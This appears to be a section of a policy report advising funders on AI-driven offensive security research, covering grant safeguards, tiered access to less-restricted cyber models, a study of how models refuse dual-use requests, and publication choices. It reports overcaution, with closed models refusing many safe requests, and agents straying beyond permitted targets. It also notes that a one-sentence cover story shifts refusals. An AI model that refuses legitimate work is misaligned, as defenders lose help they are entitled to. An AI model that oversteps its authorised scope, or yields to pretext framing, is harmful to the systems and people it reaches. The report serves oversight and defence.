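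These safeguards cost money that small teams rarely have. In the model grant, the funder might set aside $30,000 of the first stage's funding for the network and the outside check. A project that compiles a taxonomy needs none of these safeguards, and requiring the team to appoint someone to stop experiments would only teach them not to take the form seriously.

### Stopping the work

Pausing an experiment has to be fast, and almost anyone involved should be able to do it. Ending a grant can take a week or two, and the programme officer who chose the project should not make the decision. The grant agreement can specify which events lead to which response.

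| Event | What the team does at once | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches a system outside the list | Stops all runs and tells the owner and funder | Work restarts only after a repair and a new outside check |
| The program crosses the yellow line | Pauses work that could strengthen attacks | Reviewers decide within two weeks |
| The program crosses the red line | Stops that work and restricts access to the code | The grant ends unless the head of the funding organisation approves a safer plan in writing |
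| The team misses a defence criterion | Continues reporting and fixing known flaws | No further payment unless the funder gives written reasons |
| The team hid an incident | Stops all experiments | The grant ends |

The team should have a few days to dispute the facts before the funder ends a grant. It may know, for example, that the tester used the wrong version of the program. The pause stays in force during the dispute because the team could otherwise finish a dangerous tool in that time.

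#### Code and data

The team's duty to report flaws should continue after the grant ends. If the project ends with 30 unreported flaws in widely used software, deleting the list doesn't fix them, and an attacker could still find them. The closing budget therefore has to cover the time needed to report them to the maintainers.

Attack tools are harder to deal with. One Cyberagentur tender requires the contractor to hand over the whole system, including its source code and all its training data, in formats and on storage media agreed beforehand. This lets the agency check the work and prevents the contractor from keeping the only copy. The clause suits a state agency that can store such material securely, but a foundation that copied it would soon hold a collection of attack tools protected only by ordinary office security.

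For most foundations, it would be safer to have the host institution keep one encrypted copy, with two named people holding the keys and a date for deciding whether to destroy it. The team deletes the other copies and confirms this in writing. To do this reliably, it must have kept a list of every copy from the beginning, including those in backups, in cloud accounts and on students' laptops. Logs of any accident should be kept until the investigation is over.

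The funder has to secure these rights before it pays anything. Universities often own what their researchers produce, and they have little reason to accept a deletion clause after the last payment.

#### Pay for staff

The $50,000 closing payment in the model grant covers two months of salaries at $25,000 a month. Together with the two weeks between the decision and the end of a stage, it gives staff about ten weeks to find other work. They use part of that time to report the remaining flaws, write up what failed and delete the code. The funder pays the second half of the money after the team has finished these tasks.

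This payment is a cheap way to discourage researchers from hiding accidents, at less than 6% of the grant. A researcher who would lose next month's salary by reporting an accident has a strong reason to call it a technical glitch. The payment should therefore be available even when the team caused the accident, as long as the team reported it. Doctoral students may need support for longer, and the funder could let them finish a harmless part of the project, such as measuring how quickly organisations install fixes.

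#### What a funder can no longer control

A funder can withhold future payments and demand that a grantee honour the agreement, but it can't make researchers forget a method. A team that loses its grant may find another funder or continue without one. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai won a three-month hacking contest in the summer of 2026 with open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. A former grantee could use such models to continue its work without asking an AI company's permission.

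Licences have similar limits. According to Handschuh, results from the German competition may be used only in Germany, the European Economic Area and Switzerland, but teams must also make them openly available. The licence will deter a law-abiding company in Canada from using the model, but it won't stop a criminal from downloading it.

Conditions on a grantee also don't bind other people who use its work. Researchers at a Max Planck institute and three American universities developed ExploitGym, but the accident happened when OpenAI ran it, so even strict safeguards at those institutions would not have contained OpenAI's agents. A funder that pays for such a benchmark can require the team to supply it with a tested, isolated environment and a program that won't start if it detects an internet connection. A careless user could still remove this check, but would have to do so deliberately.

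If a funded tool leaks anyway, the funder can pay the team to tell maintainers which flaws the tool finds most easily and to show defenders how to recognise its attacks. In the model grant, the reserved closing money could cover the first weeks of that work. The agreement should explicitly allow this use, so that the team can start without negotiating a new grant while attackers are already trying out the tool.

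## Granting access to powerful models as well as money

A grant may not be enough for a security team to do its work, because the strongest AI models refuse many of the requests that defenders need to make. OpenAI and Anthropic now give vetted defenders access to models with fewer restrictions, often with usage credits. Both companies use tiered access, reserving stronger models or tools for users who have passed stricter checks.

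Giving a team access to a powerful model carries different risks from giving it money. A team needs months to turn money into an attack tool, but it could misuse an exploit-writing model on the first day. But the company providing the model can watch what users ask for and cut them off, while a foundation may not learn how a team spent its money until a report arrives months later.

### Why defenders ask for access

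AI companies screen requests about hacking, and their filters also block honest users. By August 2026, many defenders faced high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Hugging Face's investigators switched to open-weight models after the July attack because of the same filters.

Price is another obstacle. Anthropic charged participants in its preview of Claude Mythos $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Few security grants are that large. A company that runs its own models can probably supply such work for less than it charges customers, so credits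 are a cheap way for it to support research.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI was already preparing an access programme in December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Its models' scores in capture-the-flag tests had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. The programme became Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* announced $10 million in credits to accompany it. OpenAI provided the credits through the grant programme that had excluded offensive projects in 2023. The first recipients included Trail of Bits and Calif, which employ specialists in finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI invited applications from other teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open source software or critical infrastructure.

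On 10 August OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to find unknown flaws and build chains of exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, on a set of requests for advanced attack work, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% under ordinary conditions and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95%. OpenAI conceded that reduced safeguards bring extra risks from users and from models that behave in unintended ways, but argued that defenders' need for the models outweighed these risks.

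Red may not help a team that only reports flaws. In OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

The August announcement offered both tiers to approved individuals, but individuals can no longer apply for Red. Those who want Blue must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to meet the account rules or lose access. A foundation can't tighten its terms like this after it has paid a grant.

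#### The $1 billion commitment

On 3 September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help. OpenAI gives priority to water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks, non-profits and open source maintainers, starting in the United States. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had approval. OpenAI wants defenders to use the full amount within six months, which would average $500,000 each if it were shared among those 2,000.

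OpenAI's *Daybreak* page describes the commitment as "$1 billion in Daybreak credits", not cash. If OpenAI values the credits at its normal prices, honouring them will cost it less than $1 billion, and unused credits will cost it almost nothing. OpenAI promises neither funding nor model access in its request form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. It also tells applicants not to describe vulnerabilities or other sensitive details, which is a sensible rule for any funder's first application form.

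A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) extended Blue to every verified government body in the United States at half price. Governments can request Red, but at full price.

#### Changes since October

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and rated it Critical, like GPT-6 Astra. An organisation with Red approval needs a second approval to use it. Requests must come from approved networks by default, and OpenAI checks whether the model's actions match what the user is authorised to do, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. In OpenAI's tests without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went outside its permitted targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

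Approval for one tier does not cover every model. Under OpenAI's rules as of 30 November, a Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra only inside the workspace of an organisation that also has Red approval. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the organisation needs Red approval and has to switch Red on for each request. A grantee who writes "we have Daybreak access" in a proposal may therefore be unable to use the model the project depends on.

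### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders search important software for vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The project began with a small group of large partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations also received access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model*. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits and donated $4 million in cash to open source security groups.

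Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project in June, and that they had to meet its security requirements first. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate programme for verifying security professionals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the three tiers of the combined Cyber Verification Program.

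| Tier | Who can get it | What it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals, organisations and governments | Malware analysis, incident response, patch checks | Newest models mostly keep their normal safeguards |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development, GPT-5.6-Cyber | Authorised targets only; no access for customers |
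| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a second approval | OpenAI's strongest cyber model | Approved networks; blocks on some high-risk requests |
| Anthropic: Defense | Security teams, universities, maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Incident investigation, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities | No penetration testing |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Company and government attack teams, and testing firms | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Live blocks on ransomware and on tests of high-risk safety systems |
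| Anthropic: Specialized | A few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | The fewest blocks | Anthropic vets members with the US government |

Anthropic requires users to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, although it currently exempts some organisations whose data it had already agreed not to keep. It plans to let eligible companies keep the data on cloud systems they control.

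Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage attack exercises, with five attempts at each. Without special access, its filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the model succeeded in the other 4. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. At both companies, the big increase in attacking ability comes with the second tier. A funder should treat a grantee's move to that tier as a new stage with its own gate, even if the research plan stays the same.

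### What the programmes have fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in partners' systems and another 5,500 from its own scans of open source software. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical. The partners' figures came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

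*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 vulnerabilities had been fixed after seven months. Comparing this with the 129,000 may be unfair, because outsiders can seldom see repairs to a company's private software. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that partners had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. Anthropic said in May that verifying, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

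OpenAI has also reported that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious Firefox flaws, many of which Mozilla has fixed (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). The researchers also developed working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

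CyberScoop reported that the owners had patched everything, but ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) described some fixes as still in progress, which seems more likely. A maintainer who checked one critical finding per working day would need more than a year to check all 304.

These counts measure activity, and nobody has shown how many attacks the programmes prevented. Neither company appears to have published how often it suspends verified users for misuse. That figure would help outsiders judge whether the monitoring works.

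### Telling defensive requests from harmful ones

Without vetting, a company has to judge each request mainly by its wording. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested how well ten models and their filters do this. They built 430 tasks from known vulnerabilities and hacking exercises, and made three separate requests about each:

- analysis, which means finding a flaw in the code and explaining it;
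- a proof of concept, which triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program;
- an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something an attacker wants, such as running code or reading private data.

The researchers counted every analysis request as safe and every exploit request as risky. Proofs of concept are harder to classify because some are nearly finished attacks. Three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4 according to how much of an attacker's work it would do. A proof of concept scored 1 only shows that the flaw exists, while one scored 4 already achieves the attacker's aim or needs trivial changes to do so. The main analysis treated scores of 1 and 2 as safe, which gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

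To check the scale, the researchers gave two open-weight models a working proof of concept and asked them to turn it into an exploit. With proofs of concept that scored 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 when it started from nothing. With those that scored 3, it succeeded in 17 of 24, compared with 14 from nothing. The samples are small, but the other model, MiMo V2.6 Pro, also improved at both levels.

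Five of the seven closed models, which people can use only through their developers, refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. The researchers scored each model by adding the share of safe requests it answered to the share of risky requests it refused, then subtracting one, so a perfect model would score 1. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 0.724, but a crude rule of answering every analysis request and refusing everything else would score 0.733.

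The other two closed models answered some proof-of-concept requests, but their refusals corresponded poorly to risk. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the safer requests and 76% of the riskier ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safer requests and 13% of the riskier ones. The three open-weight models each refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests, and completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check.

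Explaining the purpose of a request didn't solve the problem. When the researchers added a sentence about a lab assignment to a smaller set of tasks, Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests (37% instead of 53%), while GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones (21% instead of 55%). An attacker can type the same sentence as a student, so it is weak evidence of a request's purpose.

Even the experts often disagreed, with any two giving a proof of concept the same score only 52.5% of the time. In 18% of comparisons, one expert's score counted as safe and the other's as risky. Better filters would help, but some requests are ambiguous no matter how carefully someone reads them. This is a good argument for tiered access, because checking who is asking and which systems they are allowed to test provides information missing from the request.

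The study does not show how well tiered access works, because the closed models were tested with their filters on. Those filters and automatic switches to other models accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. The researchers also recorded only one attempt at each request, and many of the flaws came from public collections that the models may have seen in training.

### Access compared with cash

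Access can arrive sooner than a grant. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, while a grant will likely take at least five months. A company can also start a team on the lowest tier and move it up later. But closing an account does not delete the exploits a user has already saved, and even a company that can monitor its models may notice a problem late, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack.

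Vetting favours organisations the AI company already knows. A new university group has no record of reporting flaws. If it studies new attacks, it also does not fit well into tiers written for companies, government teams and testing firms. OpenAI and Anthropic have partly answered this criticism. OpenAI says its $1 billion starts with defenders who lack the resources of large companies, and Anthropic admits open source maintainers and some individual researchers to its Defense tier.

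Credits tie a team to one supplier. OpenAI will remove one preview version of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API, the service through which other software uses its models, on 1 February 2027. Researchers who built an experiment on that version will have to move to another model, and people outside the company may be unable to repeat the original experiment. A water company that reorganises its security around free credits will also have to pay to continue when they run out.

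The arrangement also serves the supplier's business. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* points out that Anthropic sells a security product while publicising the threat from models like its own. Anthropic argues that the matter is urgent because rivals could have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. That may well be true, but Anthropic can still profit from describing the danger.

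Independent critics are in the weakest position. A researcher who wants to show that a company's safeguards fail needs the company's permission to use the restricted model, and the company may be able to read the work in progress. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, to test the model's abilities and safeguards. This provides some outside scrutiny, but both are government bodies, and academic critics have no similar right. OpenAI also lets Daybreak customers opt out of having their usage data train its models, which protects the data but doesn't make the customers independent of OpenAI.

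Some security researchers argue that the limits on Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. CyberDualEval supports part of this complaint, since the open-weight models completed most of the risky tasks it could check. It also suggests that funders could instead have grantees run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no supplier can read the work, retire the model or withdraw access. No supplier will notice misuse either, so the funder itself has to require logs and supervision.

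Credits cannot pay a maintainer's salary, and Anthropic's initial offer included $25 in credits for every dollar in cash. An independent funder can help most by supplying cash.

### A checklist for funders

A funder whose grantee wants restricted access can go through these points before signing the agreement:

1. Ask the team to try the work with a generally available model first. Anthropic's public models, for example, still allow code review and searches for flaws in the user's own source code.
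2. Name the exact model and the lowest tier that allows the work. Require a new review before the team moves up a tier.
3. Get the company's approval in writing before paying for any stage that depends on it. Neither a grant nor a purchase guarantees access, and Anthropic's Red Team reviews may take a few weeks.
4. Check that the terms cover the whole project. OpenAI does not let users pass Daybreak access to outsiders, so a team could test a hospital's network with permission but could not build the model into a service for the hospital.
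5. List the people who may use the account and remove them when they leave. Budget for security keys, an approved network and an isolated place to run agents.
6. Find out what the company stores, who can read it and whether it may use it for training. Tell maintainers if their unfixed flaws will be in that data.
7. Require the grantee to report any warning or suspension within 24 hours. The company has no duty to tell the funder.
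8. Test a fallback, such as an open-weight model, before the project depends on the restricted one. Set aside cash for the day the credits end.
9. Pay for people to check and repair what the model finds, and limit the search to what they can handle.
10. If the project evaluates the supplier, pay for the work in cash and confirm that the supplier cannot veto the findings. Include a second supplier's model where possible, so that losing access to one doesn't end the study.

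## Deciding what to publish, share or withhold

Publication is a funder's last chance to influence who gets a result. Since the 1990s, security researchers have argued about how much to reveal. Happe and colleagues describe two sides: practitioners who wanted to publish flaws openly to force companies to act, and companies and emergency response teams who wanted private notice first. Private notice followed by publication is now the usual practice for software flaws, but AI researchers have no equally settled practice.

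### The case for openness

Other researchers can check a claim properly only if they can repeat the work. A team that reports its filter stops 95% of attacks may have tested it only against weak ones, and outsiders could discover this if they had the code. The team could share the code with ten competent groups under a usage agreement instead of publishing it, but someone would have to choose the groups and might favor people they know.

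Publication can also speed up repair by drawing more people to the problem and putting pressure on reluctant companies. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2004 that openness suits open source software better than armies, since outsiders can tell an army little about where it has buried its own mines (summarised in Shevlane and Dafoe). But publication does not give an understaffed project more people to make repairs, so it may help attackers long before it leads to a fix.

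Restricted sharing favours institutions with lawyers and good connections, so a small hospital may be the last to receive a defence. In The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made a similar argument for distributing restricted AI models more widely so that people could use them to fix vulnerabilities. However, a small hospital can rarely do much with research code. It needs an update that installs itself, and criminals can use the code while the hospital waits for one. Poorer defenders therefore benefit most when researchers publish the defence in a form that is ready to use.

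Publishing results also lets outsiders judge the funder. If every result stays secret, they can't tell whether the funder paid for a useful defence or an unnecessary attack tool, and the funder can hide a failure by calling it dangerous. A funder could solve much of this problem by publishing the test results and its reasons for withholding the tool, but outsiders would still have to trust its account of what it withheld.

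Secrecy is weak protection, because files leak and other people make the same discoveries. The University of Washington team behind Grover, the fake-news generator, used this argument to defend its release. Richard Socher of Salesforce first criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2 because he thought such models were not dangerous. He later accepted that they were, and argued that the danger was a reason to release them. But imperfect secrecy can still keep a tool from less capable attackers, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable ones.

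### The case for restraint

Files are easy to copy, so if a tool is released for defenders, any attacker can get it too. But fixes are just as easy to copy, and if an equally good attack tool is already freely available, withholding another one mostly inconveniences defenders.

A funder cannot take back a published result, so it has good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain. But the delay should have an end date, because waiting can also cause permanent harm, for example if criminals break into a hospital through a flaw that researchers already knew about. Staff also leave and software changes, so after two years nobody may be able to run the unpublished work.

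Withholding an attack method makes most sense when the flaw has no patch, because publishing the method helps attackers and gives defenders nothing to install. But users who know about the weakness can still stop relying on the system for important work, and the company selling it has little incentive to tell them. In such cases, researchers should usually disclose that the weakness exists without explaining how to exploit it.

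### Splitting a result into parts

Most projects produce several parts, and each can have its own release rule, though debates about openness often treat a project as a single thing to release or keep secret. The table lists four options for each part. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

| Part | Publish | Delay | Share with vetted parties | Withhold |
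|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The usual choice | Until a specific flaw has a fix | Operators who need an early warning | Almost never |
| Method | If it is already public or a defence depends on it | Until most users have installed the fix | Teams building defences | Steps that add danger but little understanding |
| Measurements | The usual choice | If they point to an unfixed product | Raw logs that contain working attacks | Names of organisations that are still exposed |
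| Defence | The usual choice, ready to install | If it reveals a flaw that others still have to fix | A detector that attackers could practise against | Private settings, such as a detector's alarm threshold |
| Code | Defensive code, and attacks that no longer work | Exploits for flaws with a fix on the way | Attack code that others need to check a claim | Code that gives attackers a clear new ability |
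| Data | Old or harmless examples | Lists of unfixed flaws | Working attacks for testing defences | Passwords and personal data |
| Model weights | Models no better at attacking than free ones | Until free models catch up | Supervised use on the host's own machines | Models trained to attack that clearly beat free ones |

Keeping the finding secret rarely works for long, and it deprives the public of the warning. But attackers learn from publication that something is possible, which may save them months of failed attempts. Redacting a few pages doesn't remove that information, so a funder that could not accept publication should think hard before paying for the project.

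Some apparent compromises offer little protection. Happe and colleagues note that language models can now convert a program released without its source code back into readable code. Releasing the source code makes any safeguards easier to remove. A large dataset of working attacks can be almost as useful to a criminal as the program that generated them.

A team can also change the order of release. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra effort into defensive tools and advice and publishing those more freely than the rest. The Grover team published its code and data immediately but at first shared the larger model's weights only with researchers who asked by email. It released the weights to everyone several months later.

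### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure, in which maintainers hear of a flaw before the public does, usually follows these steps:

1. The researcher confirms the flaw on a system they own or have permission to test, and writes a report that lets someone else reproduce it.
2. They send the report privately to the maintainer. If nobody answers, they can ask a coordinator for help, such as a national computer emergency team.
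3. The two sides agree on a publication date. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, has made 90 days the best-known deadline. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has traditionally allowed 45 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero allows only seven.
4. The maintainer writes a fix and the researcher checks it. If several products share the flaw, a coordinator tries to get all the fixes released on the same day.
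5. The maintainer releases the fix with a public notice that says which versions are affected.
6. The researcher waits for users to install it, often for about 30 days, and then publishes the technical details. If the deadline passes without a fix, they may publish anyway, ideally with advice on how users can protect themselves.

A disclosure deadline stops a company from ignoring a vulnerability report indefinitely, but AI has made it harder to choose a good deadline. Maintainers with hundreds of new reports may need more than 90 days, while attackers need less time than before to turn a fix into an exploit. Waiting 30 days after a fix is released before publishing the details is useful only if users install the fix quickly, because an attacker can study the fix without the researcher's paper.

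#### Why trained models are harder

The process relies on someone being able to supply a complete fix, but retraining a model may only make an attack succeed less often. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

The same attack may work on models from ten competing companies. If the researcher tells all ten, the details are more likely to leak, but a company that isn't told cannot protect its customers. In Happe and Cito's study of papers on attacking agents, no team that bypassed a model's safeguards reported telling any developer.

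A modified disclosure process can still help. The researcher tells the developers whose models the attack defeats, as well as organisations that have built those models into important services, and gives the developers time to add filters or block the accounts of people using the attack. A complete fix may never exist, so it is more realistic to wait until a fixed date before publishing, or until a test is met, such as the attack succeeding less than half as often.

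### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* and described its limited release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from software security, although GPT-2 had no flaw to patch. OpenAI published a technical paper, a small version of the model and code for generating text. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news, spam and impersonations.

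OpenAI then released larger versions over about nine months. Their sizes below are in millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights.

| 2019 | Parameters (millions) | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 | Sample text from all four sizes; access to the larger versions for selected partners |
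| August | 774 | A legal agreement that other organisations could use to share models |
| November | 1,558 | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, which left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew, according to its 2019 report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Four universities and research centres studied the full model before the public could download it. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The score rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next size, but only to 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model.

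A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of text from the largest GPT-2 model, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. It published the detector to help researchers, but admitted that doing so would also help people avoid detection.

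By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this does not show that delaying GPT-2's release prevented any. Criminals may have had little use for the model, or may have used it without anyone noticing, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. There was also no way to compare the outcome with that of an immediate release.

The delay did not stop determined researchers from replicating GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an independent researcher who announced that he had replicated the model and would publish it, but later changed his mind. Two master's students at Brown University did publish their own version before OpenAI released its largest one. They wanted to show that an attacker could easily do the same.

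One of the students, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays for software flaws often last only about a month, so several months was too long for GPT-2. The comparison is imperfect because a software delay usually ends when a patch is ready, and GPT-2 had no patch to wait for. But he raised a real problem with staged release, which is deciding when to stop waiting. OpenAI decided by looking at partners' research, signs of misuse and what other groups could already build.

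A similar plan failed in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its developer let people use the model online and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the online launch, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, according to the same paper. A leak can therefore end a staged release before the research produces useful results.

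When a developer chooses which partners get early access, a critic may soften an unfavourable finding for fear of losing that access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make the choice instead. A group of funders could set up a small version for the projects they support. They should also pay for research during the delay before wider release, since the delay achieves little if nobody studies the risk or builds a defence.

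### The 2026 study of AI-driven worms

In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues), which presents evidence that freely available AI models could power a new kind of worm, or self-copying program. The paper discusses the risk of misuse before its introduction and explains what the team restricted. It shows how researchers can handle a dangerous result when no single company can fix the problem.

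The team began taking precautions well before publication. It didn't give the prototype features for hiding from defenders, because it could demonstrate the threat without them. Leaving out such features is a reliable safeguard because no one can then steal them. The team also told university officials how sensitive the experiments were so that the officials could help protect the equipment.

#### Review and government briefings

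Before releasing the paper, the researchers consulted several university offices and found that the university had to design new procedures for such work. They also briefed several Canadian government bodies. In their public answers to questions, they say they asked the authorities how to disclose the work without helping attackers.

These briefings were a reasonable substitute for telling a maintainer, but they gave other countries no head start. The paper invited foreign governments to get in touch, but by then attackers could read it too. Briefing more governments early would have been fairer, though each one would have made a leak more likely, and some might have wanted the worm for themselves.

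#### What the team released

The researchers published the finding, their measurements and advice for defenders. They withheld the code, the name of the AI model and important details of the design. When deciding whether to remove a detail, they considered whether other researchers could understand the threat without it.

They promised to publish the simulated network used for the tests and an account of how they had contained the worm. Other teams could then test defences without building their own network. Attackers could also practise on the published network, but it is much less dangerous than the worm, and a safe place to test defences is expensive to build. They promised to release the material "upon publication", and the paper was still under peer review when the preprint came out in June.

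Qualified researchers would be able to request the worm's code after vetting and under a usage agreement, but the university was still setting up this process when the preprint appeared. For a time, defenders could read about the threat but not examine the code. A funder could avoid this gap by paying to set up the vetting process before the results are ready.

#### Whether the balance was right

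The University of Toronto's engineering news announcement claimed that the researchers had removed any information that could aid attackers. The paper claims only to limit information that would materially increase the risk. That is more believable, because even a heavily redacted paper shows attackers that the idea works.

Withholding details also makes the result harder to check. Dan Lahav, who runs the security company Irregular, told the newspaper that reported the study that attacks which work in a laboratory often do much less damage outside it. Outsiders can't tell whether that is true of this attack, because the paper withholds the model's name and much of the design. Lie reviewed the paper and was not on the team, but he works at the same university. An independent reviewer from another institution with full access would have made the claims more convincing.

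The researchers argued that keeping silent would have been unethical because criminals and governments were probably doing similar work. But the team offered no public evidence of such work, and it is hard to know whether publication helped defenders more than it helped attackers. On the whole, the decision seems sound, because the public needed the warning and the team withheld the parts most useful to a criminal.

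The research was funded by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and by a Canadian research council grant in partnership with the company ServiceNow and the government's defence research agency. The paper's list of precautions credits the university and government bodies but includes no separate role for the funders, though the defence agency may have been among the bodies the team briefed. Guan and colleagues want the field to develop shared rules for redaction and access, and to have experts review containment plans separately from the science. Funders are well placed to pay for both the rule-making and the reviews.

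### What to settle before paying

A funder and a researcher should agree on the rules for publishing, sharing or withholding results before the first payment. Once a paper is finished, the researcher has strong reasons to publish it, and a funder that waits until then to object will probably face a dispute.

Openness should be the default, and the funder should have to justify any delay in publication. If researchers had to prove that a result was harmless, they could publish little, since almost any security finding could help an attacker. The agreement should also protect unwelcome results, so that a funder cannot delay a paper because it shows that the funder's preferred defence failed.

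A security expert with no stake in the project should decide disputed cases, because the funder may be too cautious and the researchers need publications for their careers. Either side should be able to appeal to a small panel. The expert and the panel must both decide quickly. Many conferences accept papers only once or a few times a year, so a three-month delay could set a doctoral student back much longer.

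#### Open-access and university rules

Open-access rules usually require a paper to be free to read once published, but they rarely require researchers to release every file. Data-sharing rules often allow exceptions. For example, Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, lets grantees keep data closed for security reasons. Problems arise when a funder requires all code and outputs to be open source, as one Foresight Institute programme does. A team whose other funder restricts release could then be unable to comply with both agreements.

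Many research universities refuse grants that let a sponsor veto publication, but they will often accept a delay, commonly 30 to 90 days, so that the sponsor can read a draft. Doctoral students may have to publish their thesis to graduate, so supervisors should plan theses that can pass without including restricted code.

#### Export controls

Export controls cover some attack tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on arms and dual-use goods, added items related to intrusion software. Researchers, bug-bounty platforms and large companies complained that the original wording would obstruct routine work, such as reporting a flaw to a company abroad. Happe and colleagues recount that the United States declined to adopt that wording and that later changes left more room for legitimate security work. The EU applies its own controls through Regulation 2021/821.

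Export controls can make it harder to share a tool privately than to publish it. American and European controls generally exempt material that anyone can freely obtain, so a team might need no licence to post a tool online but need one to send it to a trusted colleague in another country. It is therefore worth asking the university's export officer before promising anyone access, though avoiding a licence is a poor reason to publish a dangerous tool.

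US export controls exempt much university research on the condition that researchers are free to publish it. If a sponsor can block publication, the project may lose the exemption, and a foreign student in the same laboratory could need a licence to see controlled material. A funder should therefore limit its restrictions to specific tools and leave the paper as free of them as possible.

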